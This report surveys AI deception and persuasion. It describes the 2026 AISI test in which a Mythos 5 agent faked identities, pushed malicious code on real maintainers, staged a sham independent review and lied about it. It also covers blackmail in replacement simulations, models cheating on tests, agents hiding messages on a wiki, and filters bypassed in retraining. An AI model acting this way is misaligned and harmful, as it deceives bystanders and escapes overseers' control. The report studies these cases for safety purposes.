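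That agent first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then searched public software projects for words related to the exercise and wrongly connected one of them with its target. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who had nothing to do with the test, invented an identity, submitted a change containing malicious code, and emailed the maintainers urging them to approve it. It switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke the language, The Decoder reports.

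A bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent publicly denied this, then used another invented account to pose as a reviewer who had read the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the model's reasoning published by AISI, the agent planned to wait a few minutes so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the original account to thank the new one for its independent check. This was the kind of faked consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear from AI swarms, though it was aimed at only a handful of readers.

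XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer pointed out faults, the agent called them an "honest mistake", pretended to correct them and tried to put the malicious code back. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

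AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but thought several cases came close to harm, because only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

### How often it happened, and under what conditions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined. Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is larger because that interval assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

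AISI had made the behaviour easier in several ways. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs had faulty instructions, which made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI suspects that models are more likely to try forbidden solutions when a task is nearly impossible, but some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

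The test therefore can't show how often the same model would deceive people in an ordinary office job. AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts for earlier cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI also planned an independent review with METR, the successor to the group that ran the GPT-4 test in 2023. That review had not yet taken place when AISI and Anthropic published their own analyses on 23 October. Both detailed accounts therefore come from organisations with a stake in the matter, since AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model.

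### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person

In its reasoning, the agent called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely mistook them for characters, lying to them would be more like bluffing in a game than like fraud. In August, AISI said the evidence on this was mixed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let some copies of the model carry on with the task and asked others directly whether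 continuing would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the copies that carried on with the task attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as fictional were often poor. For example, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never send an agent after a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes the point in dispute, that the exercise had sent it after the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion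 that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task.

Anthropic had found a similar bias in September, when it studied a different incident, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software during a security exercise. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the task seems to have biased the model towards concluding that they weren't. The model did stop when it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet.

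The behaviour is hard to excuse as an honest mistake, because in the replays new evidence changed what the model said about the maintainer but not what it did. The replays are weaker evidence because they took place in a simulation, and a model could have correctly suspected this. The researchers also had to rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its actions.

### Hacking on request, or a stubborn pattern

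Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. On this view, the incident is an example of reward hacking, an old problem in which a system achieves the goal it was given in a way its designers didn't want. Mitchell worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do damage. Simon Willison, a programmer who quoted AISI's technical report on a blog, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters.

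Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that many developers have had such incidents. AI companies still haven't prevented this behaviour, even though they stand to lose billions from it, so Hobbhahn thinks the problem is probably hard to fix and not a quirk of one company's training. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of confinement, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

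Part of this dispute is about words. Mitchell and Hobbhahn agree that the agent was pursuing the goal people gave it in a way they hadn't approved. They disagree about how much the set-up explains this and how much the model does. Researchers can test that by giving many models the same set-up. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with 100 simulated security exercises, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the reasons models gave in the runs where the models stopped before doing so.

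| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
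| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

All eight models received similar requests to hack, but their rates ranged from 0% to 60%, so the request alone doesn't explain the behaviour. This counts against the simplest reading of Mitchell's remark. The results also partly support Hobbhahn, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outsiders. GPT-5.5's rate was 0%, but it mostly stopped when something got in its way, so it might have gone ahead if the attack had been easier.

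The low rates for Anthropic's newer models suggest that a developer can reduce the behaviour, but the two organisations disagree about the cause. Anthropic says better training may have helped. AISI points out that the newer models more often suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

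Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case of deception, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks and made some of their edits under an account name that looked identical to an administrator's. Milder rule-breaking is common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability tests.

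Incidents as serious as these seem to be rare in absolute terms. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of unplanned internet access and found four comparable incidents, none of them AISI's. But the model had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of those transcripts, so the count is weak evidence of how often a model would attack someone if it could.

### Whose aim it was

The July incident best fits the weakest sense of a model pursuing its own aims, in which it pursues an assigned goal by unapproved means. AISI explains the agent's actions as an attempt to solve the exercise. Its lies, denials and plan to return under another name all make sense as ways to get one change approved. Anthropic likewise found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents it had studied earlier.

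The messages to other agents are the hardest detail to explain. An agent trying only to finish its own run had little to gain from telling others how to use its accounts, unless it expected help in return. One possible explanation is that the model was trying to get the challenge solved, whichever copy solved it. That would still be an assigned goal, but pursued more broadly than the operators intended. Agents with a shared task can also cooperate in large numbers. According to Techdirt's summary, METR's investigation of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face found that about 700 OpenAI agents had worked on the attack together, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

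The maintainer faced the same false reviewer whether the agent wanted power or only a good score. But if it only wanted a good score, the incident supports a narrower conclusion. An agent that stops once it has the data is much less dangerous than one that would use the maintainer again for a larger plan.

### From the hired worker to the maintainer

People set up much more of the earlier cases. In the 2023 GPT-4 test, the model contributed little more than the excuse it gave the hired worker.

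In 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations in which models controlled an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that the company would soon replace the model with a new system, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers had left the model few ways to prevent its replacement other than blackmail. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other developers did so in about 80% or more.

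The rate is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in real life, because the researchers supplied the motive, the secret and hardly any alternative. In a version where they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it made the threat in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 7% of those where it said it was a test. In the AISI replays, by contrast, Mythos 5 went on attacking regardless of what it said about the maintainer.

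In one variation, the researchers removed the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, leaving only the plan to replace the model. Many models still resorted to blackmail, apparently to stay in operation for its own sake, which comes closer to an aim that nobody assigned. But they could also have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, since a scenario with a secret affair and a deadline closely resembles such a story.

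| | GPT-4 test, 2023 | Blackmail simulations, 2025 | AISI incident, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | A real worker | A fictional executive | Real maintainers and a student |
| Who brought that person in | The researchers | The researchers | The agent |
| What the model contributed | A false excuse | A threat | The choice of targets, the identities and the lies |
| Human help during the task | Yes | No | No |

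Over three years, a growing share of the deception came from the models rather than from people. These three cases can't establish a trend, because they involved different tasks and became famous for being alarming. But the 2026 case answers an objection to the earlier ones, that models deceive people only when researchers have arranged for them to deal with a person and left them no other way to proceed.

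In another, less clear case, an AI system attacked the reputation of a software developer who had refused to accept AI-written code. The Decoder notes that a human was at least partly behind the attack. Investigators can't tell whether an agent was told to attack someone unless they can see the instructions it received.

### Training that rewards approval

Training on users' ratings can make a model dishonest as well as agreeable. Suppose a booking assistant fails to reserve a table. If it admits this, the annoyed user gives it a low rating, but if it says the table is booked, the user gives it a high rating and finds out the truth only at the restaurant. Training on those ratings makes the false answer more likely, because the ratings aren't checked against what the model actually did.

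In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained small models on ratings from simulated users who wanted therapy, advice or help with bookings. The models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage harmful habits when a user seemed to want encouragement. In some experiments, only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, and the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others properly.

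This is unsurprising, as a simple example shows. Suppose 98 users in 100 reward only honest answers, and the other two, who are vulnerable, reward only manipulative ones. A model that treats everyone alike does best by being honest, which pleases 98 users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. Greater skill at reading people can therefore make manipulation earn more reward and make it harder to find. Testers who sampled 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

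Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation instead. The experiment shows what training on user ratings can produce, but it doesn't measure how manipulative commercial chatbots are, because the users were simulated and companies don't train models on user ratings alone.

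Developers now do much of their training with automatic graders, which score a model's work on a task. A model could learn to do the task well, or to do whatever the grader seems to reward. These usually lead to the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it did. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

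This is good evidence that training can strengthen a model's tendency to please the grader at the expense of the people it is supposed to serve. It doesn't show that the released o3, which did have safety training, behaves the same way. It also isn't by itself evidence of manipulation, since a model can please a grader by doing honest work. Manipulation becomes a risk when the grader is a person, or a program that imitates one, and a misleading answer scores better than an honest one.

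The same kind of pressure might explain the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, on what they call indirect evidence, that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not it is true. Anthropic, which can inspect the training, found examples of such biased reasoning in it but no single cause, and the bias didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic also found that adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced the bias. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's evidence gives it only limited support.

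### What would show a persistent goal

An agent with a hidden goal and an agent that is only trying to finish its task might tell a maintainer the same lie, so the lie is weak evidence of a hidden goal. To use invented numbers, an observer might start by thinking there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If such a model would pressure the maintainer in 30% of runs, and an ordinary task-focused model would do so in 20%, seeing this pressure once should raise the observer's estimate only to about 1.5%.

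An action that makes no sense for the assigned task is far stronger evidence of a hidden goal. Suppose a model with a hidden goal would secretly spoil its own work in 5% of runs, and an ordinary model in 0.05%. Seeing this happen once would raise the same observer's estimate of the probability that the model has a hidden goal from 1% to about 50%.

To look for such actions, researchers could let the agent find the protected data early and see whether it still pursues the maintainer. An agent that was pursuing the maintainer only to get the data would have no reason to continue. Researchers could also change the task and leave the opportunity in place. If a model keeps seeking the same thing from people, such as money or access, while translating a manual, planning a trip and debugging a program, the tasks themselves can't easily explain it. A preference that persisted even when it made the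 model fail at its assigned work would be stronger evidence still.

Some recent simulations come near this last test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who had worked on the blackmail study, describe models that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A model that does this puts an outcome it wasn't asked to produce ahead of the job it was given. However, the scenarios were experimental, and a single result could reflect a passing response to the material. To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would need to find it pushing towards the same outcome in very different settings.

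A model with a hidden goal might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This shows that the model's statements depend on who it expects to read them. It doesn't show that the model is protecting a goal, because a model trained to make a good impression would do the same. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could keep the task the same while teaching a model different beliefs about who is watching and what they want. A model that seeks approval should change its behaviour to suit each audience, while one with a persistent goal should return to the same outcome whenever it believes that nobody who could stop it is watching.

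## Whether an AI could get people to do its work

Even a model with a lasting goal of its own would need someone to agree to help, and the software maintainer in the July incident refused. People might act for a model because it pays them, because it misleads them about who is asking or why, or because they feel loyal to it or share its cause. The model would need much more persuasive skill in some of these cases than in others.

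A model that pays people to do its work hardly needs to persuade them. A courier who carries a parcel across town for $20 only has to believe that the money will arrive. The model's job is closer to managing, because it has to write clear instructions, pick someone reliable and check the result. Deceiving people takes more skill when the request is stranger. Few couriers ask what a parcel is for, so a model could leave that out, but someone who guards a password will expect an explanation that holds up under questions.

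People usually take weeks to become loyal to a model, although this can happen without the model trying to win their loyalty. A model can make use of shared beliefs more quickly, because it only has to find people who already agree and suggest something for them to do. In petition experiments, for example, the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

### A marketplace for hiring people

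On 1 February 2026, the software engineer Alex Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) explains how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches workers' profiles by location and hourly rate. The agent then messages a worker or advertises a task that anyone can apply for. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, usually a photo stamped with the time or place, and the agent approves it.

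The known jobs are mostly small. Semafor mentions an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to bring more beer when it noticed the supply was low. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its backer Y Combinator, lists an AI-managed laundromat among the company's trials.

The site's sign-up figures are a poor measure of how many people work there. When the company claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes in *Rent-a-Human*. By March the company claimed over 590,000, and RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, later listed more than 787,000. Signing up is free, so many may only have been curious. Tani told reporters that workers had completed about 5,500 jobs by March, which is less than one for every hundred people registered.

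The site seems to have far more workers than work. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, looked for jobs there for two days and earned nothing, despite cutting the asking price to $5 an hour. Landes also describes a $40 errand to collect a parcel that drew 30 applicants and still didn't get done. An agent on the site would have little trouble finding applicants, but might have more trouble getting one to finish the job.

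### What 303 advertisements asked for

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) is the closest look at the early site. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 tasks that the site showed publicly. Many tasks had room for several workers, and the places added up to 12,049, the same number that the home page displayed as "total bounties". The site was therefore probably counting places as tasks, and the figure of roughly 11,000 job advertisements that journalists reported in the following weeks may have the same flaw.

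The paper's totals conflict, but even by the highest, requesters had filled under 3% of the places. Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 showed no worker hired, because a requester can close a task without hiring anyone. If Tani's 5,500 completed jobs include tasks like these, workers completed fewer than 5,500.

Two researchers independently judged whether each task was abusive and sorted the abusive ones into six kinds, including opening accounts for fraud, impersonating someone, gathering information about places or people, and faking popularity on social media. The paper's breakdown by kind implies that 33 of the 303 tasks (11%) were abusive, since it contains 35 labels and two tasks have two labels each, while its section on screening counts 51 (17%).

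The paper's summary also misstates the price. It gives $25 per worker as the median for abusive tasks, but in the body of the paper that is the median for all tasks, excluding two joke offers. Abusive tasks were mostly cheaper, since 30 of the 35 labels belong to kinds of task with a median price of $13 or less.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tried seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as suspicious keywords, requests to move the conversation elsewhere, and many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 tasks, 51 abusive and one harmless. The test was biased in the rules' favour, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 tasks and counted two borderline tasks as abusive after the rules had caught them. A fair test would use new tasks. Posters who knew about the rules could also reword their advertisements to avoid them.

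### People or models behind the advertisements

Of the 303 tasks, 99 came through "programmatic" channels, meaning that software submitted them instead of someone filling in a form on the website. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, since a person can write a short program to post tasks. The site's labels don't help, because it labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every poster who used software.

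Mehta and Deshkumar found further signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some advertisements told workers to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. These are good signs that software posted the tasks, but a person could still have chosen the goal. The researchers say they directly observed people using the site for abuse, but only "partially observed" agents acting beyond what their owners intended.

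Their best candidates for the second group are odd but harmless. An account called "Cursor Agent" outsourced parts of a programming job, apparently from inside a code editor. Another asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A third offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote "I need a body". A person could have written any of these for fun or publicity. Becher reports that Rogers found supposedly independent agents that their human owners were closely managing to promote AI companies.

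A later sample suggests the same. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 advertisements on 31 May. All but one came from RentAHuman, and two rival sites were almost empty. Of the 981 advertisements, 779 described real tasks. The labels attributed 676 of these to humans and 72 to agents or bots, and those 72 came from only 20 names. Three-quarters of the agent-labelled tasks involved physical action, compared with 45% of the human-labelled ones. That fits the idea that agents hire people for what software can't do, but nobody verified the labels, and 30 of the 72 tasks were research fieldwork.

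The marketplace shows that an agent with money and permission can hire someone for an errand, but there is no clear case of a model using the site for a purpose its owner hadn't approved.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have worked on a model's behalf without pay. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

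*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and in 13% the writer said their work depended on it. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others were angry mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice. Among the 31 posts that described the change as forced on users, about half appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the posts with little or no mention of lost choice. With so few posts, this is only weak evidence that the way OpenAI removed the model helped turn private grief into a campaign.

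The campaign lasted for months. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the shares are approximate.

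Both studies used public posts, so they can't show whether GPT-4o ever asked anyone to defend it. Users gave their own reasons for defending it, saying they had lost a companion or a tool for their work and deserved a say. Even the model's best-known words about its own end were a eulogy that OpenAI had it write at the GPT-5 launch.

A model can benefit from loyalty that it never sought, though. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Training could produce this tendency without anyone approving it, if the warmth that earns good ratings also makes users fight to keep the model. A company may then find it harder to withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. One member of OpenAI's staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025, while it was still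 in service.

The outcome suggests that this kind of loyalty has limited power. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as the protest was reaching its peak. The campaign kept the model available for at most 190 more days, and attachment may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI also said that some users needed more time to move their work to another model.

### Personas that users pass on

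In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay based on reading hundreds of Reddit accounts or more, Adele Lopez described people who became devoted to chatbot personas. Usually, a user first reported having "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT, a named character that claimed to be conscious. The user then posted on the persona's behalf and often took up a project for it. Some shared prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few of these prompts, and about half worked. Other users saved descriptions that could recreate a persona on another company's model, founded online groups, or wrote manifestos meant to end up in the training data of future models.

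Lopez had recorded 115 cases by then, and guessed in the discussion below the essay that the true number was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that a project followed in about 30% of cases. Lopez searched for people who post about their chatbots, so the sample leaves out anyone who had a similar experience but did nothing for the persona.

Lopez argues that the persona is the one acting, and that many of these users weren't the sort to start such projects by themselves. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, and their number rose sharply around April 2025, soon after OpenAI updated the model. The same themes, especially spirals and "recursion", appeared in many users' writings. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports similar talk of resonance, persistence and a coming unity in experiments where ideas spread from one model to another. People therefore probably didn't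 supply all of the content themselves.

The users may still have supplied much of the motive. One commenter on the essay objected that users who think an AI is conscious and in danger may be trying to help it, and so would be misguided altruists rather than victims of a parasite. Another compared the model to a curved mirror that enlarges the user's half-formed ideas. A third described entering a months-long altered state after setting out to study such personas. Lopez found the pattern most often among people who were interested in mysticism, used cannabis or psychedelics heavily, or had a history of mental illness.

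Neither the personas nor anyone else needs to plan the spread. Suppose one persona in a hundred happens to encourage its user to share the prompt that created it, and the number of such personas doubles every month. After seven months there are 128 of them, more than the 99 others combined. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same cases, likewise separates what a persona intends from how well its pattern spreads. A persona that sincerely asks for peaceful friendship could still belong to a pattern that harms people.

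False beliefs can also grow without anyone planning it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can end up firmly believing something false after talking to a chatbot that favours agreement. Limiting the chatbot to true statements, or warning the user about flattery, made this rarer but didn't prevent it. Full chat logs would make it clearer whether the chatbot or the user led, but Lopez found only a few. In one log from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the chatbot did lead the user, who had brought articles and friends' accounts as evidence against the AI being conscious. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something secret.

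### What gets in the way

Even before the police get involved, a model that hires strangers has to deal with workers who fail to turn up, misunderstand instructions or send fake proof. If a plan needs 20 errands and each worker has an 80% chance of doing one properly, the whole plan works about 1% of the time with one worker per errand. With three workers on each errand it works about 85% of the time, but the model then has 60 strangers to manage, any of whom might report something odd.

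Helpers also lose interest when they find out what a job is for. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reports that Rogers eventually got a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic, but ignored the follow-up message after learning that the job was a publicity stunt for a startup. The delivery wasn't dangerous, and a worker with good reason to be suspicious would presumably quit sooner.

Payments leave traces. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* reports that RentAHuman pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and that it refused to offer tasks to someone registering from Iran. The owner of an agent's account may also see the payments on a statement. Cryptocurrency, which Becher lists as another way to pay, is harder to connect to a person. A model might even get small favours without paying. Mehta or Deshkumar applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page,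 followed it and sent proof, but received no reply or payment.

Workers may be less reluctant to take on dubious tasks than one would hope. One advertisement for opening accounts drew 87 applications, and another seeking help to get around login checks drew 79, while the median task on the site drew 29. Applying takes little effort, and some applicants may not have understood the request or may have backed out later. But many people were willing to do dubious online work before AI agents began hiring. In *Bad Job*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino examined abusive tasks on small job sites. Research cited by Mehta and Deshkumar classed about 30% of the jobs on one large freelance site as abusive.

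A model could also hide a harmful purpose by splitting the work among several people. The JURIST piece describes a hypothetical agent that has several people each report one ordinary fact about the same target, so that only the agent sees all the facts together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise warns that screening has to consider how harmless-looking tasks combine. Splitting the work would work best for collecting information, which takes little skill. It would work much less well for a job that needs one expert for several weeks, because the expert would see enough to start asking questions.

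Loyal helpers would put up with more, but the ones known so far have not been discreet. They post constantly, start groups and publish the prompts. This behavior is nearly useless for a secret plan, though it is useful for a public campaign. People with delusions could be an exception. One user in the chat logs came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. Someone who believes this might do things no paid worker would, but they would also be hard to direct and likely to alarm the people around them.

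The evidence is therefore strong only for small, legal favours. People run errands for agents, and sign petitions or give away pennies after a short chat with a model. The evidence for sustained help comes from the GPT-4o campaign and the persona projects, which were public, mostly lawful and at least partly the users' own idea. People have applied to advertisements for criminal work, but humans probably wrote those advertisements, and there is hardly any record of the work being finished. No model in these cases is known to have set out by itself to recruit a person for a crime and succeeded.

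### A harmless way to find out more

YeckehZaare suggests showing workers different descriptions of the same task and comparing how willing they are to accept it. Researchers could go further and pay people to do real but harmless tasks, such as counting the bicycles outside a library. They could randomly vary the pay, whether the advertisement names a person, an AI or nobody as the employer, and whether it includes a request to keep the job secret. Halfway through, some workers would find a planted clue that the stated purpose was false.

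The researchers would then count how many workers accepted, asked questions, quit or reported the job. Everyone would get full pay whatever they did, and an explanation afterwards. If 1% of workers would report a suspicious job, a trial with 300 workers would have a 95% chance of producing at least one report. Offering the same people a slightly odder task each week for two months would show whether they become more compliant or more careful.

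A separate test could show whether models recruit people unprompted. Researchers would give an agent a task with one physical step, connect it to a copy of a marketplace staffed by actors, and not mention hiring. To test loyalty, they could repeat the month-long companion trial and truthfully tell all users that the chatbot will soon go offline. Half of the chatbots, chosen at random, would ask their users to object, and the others would say nothing about it. If users objected equally often in both groups, they would be acting on their own motives.

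No ethical trial can measure how many people would commit a serious crime for a model. But if acceptance fell steeply as the requests became stranger than counting bicycles, it would be harder to believe that a model could simply buy help with a serious crime.

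## What defences exist and how well they work

Defences against persuasive AI can act on the model, the person it is talking to or the company that releases it, or they can work through the law. Developers and lawmakers have aimed most of these defences at people misusing AI. Fewer would stop a model that deceives somebody because that is the easiest way to finish its task, as the agent in the July 2026 incident did.

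### Training models to refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the research group FAR.AI tests whether this training covers persuasion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which records whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Researchers can therefore test models on topics like terrorism, where measuring how many people a chatbot could persuade would be unethical.

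The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories cover harmless facts and harmless opinions, such as the opinion that cake is better than pie. The other four cover controversial claims, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI (for example, by giving the model unrestricted access to a computer), and clearly harmful acts such as abduction.

Researchers tell a model to persuade a user of one of these statements. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disbelieving it, and the conversation lasts three rounds. An evaluator model labels whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade, and another model identifies refusals. The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of the messages they checked, and on 77% of those about clearly harmful acts. It gives only yes-or-no labels because it judged degrees of persuasion poorly.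 On a 100-step scale, only 2% of its ratings matched the strength the researchers had asked for.

A model that refused to help with a crime would often still try to persuade someone else to commit it. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with clearly harmful acts, but when researchers asked it to persuade someone to carry them out, it tried in 59 cases. Its developers had probably concentrated on requests for direct help.

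*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. The table shows how often each company's models tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics.

| Developer | Tested in 2025 | Tested in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: under 10% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: under 10% |
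| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: nearly all |

OpenAI's progress looks larger here than it was, because its o3 model already refused nearly all such requests in 2025. After FAR.AI reported its first findings to Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts, according to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro lost that improvement. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics when the user selected low reasoning, and on 25% at the high setting. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the reversal shows that a fix in one version may not carry over to the next.

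Google's outside testers had found few overtly harmful responses from Gemini 3 Pro when they ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy. FAR.AI's result was much less reassuring, perhaps because it explicitly told the model to persuade. A refusal rate applies only to the instructions tested, and somebody planning harm will try several.

Refusals offer less protection against a model acting without approval, because an agent that decides by itself to deceive a stranger has no request to refuse. Even when given explicit requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of them, up from almost none in earlier models. Kowal and colleagues accept that obeying such an instruction differs from secretly building someone's trust.

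### Retraining and monitoring

Further training can remove the refusals a model learned in training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this on their own computer, where the developer can't see it happen, close their account or recall the model. Earlier experiments showed that even a small model can become a strong persuader after retraining.

Keeping the parameters private doesn't fully solve this, because companies also let customers pay to retrain their models. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, using a method that got harmful examples past the service's filters. Retraining cut the model's refusal rate from between 10% and 40%, depending on the kind of harmful topic, to at most 3%.

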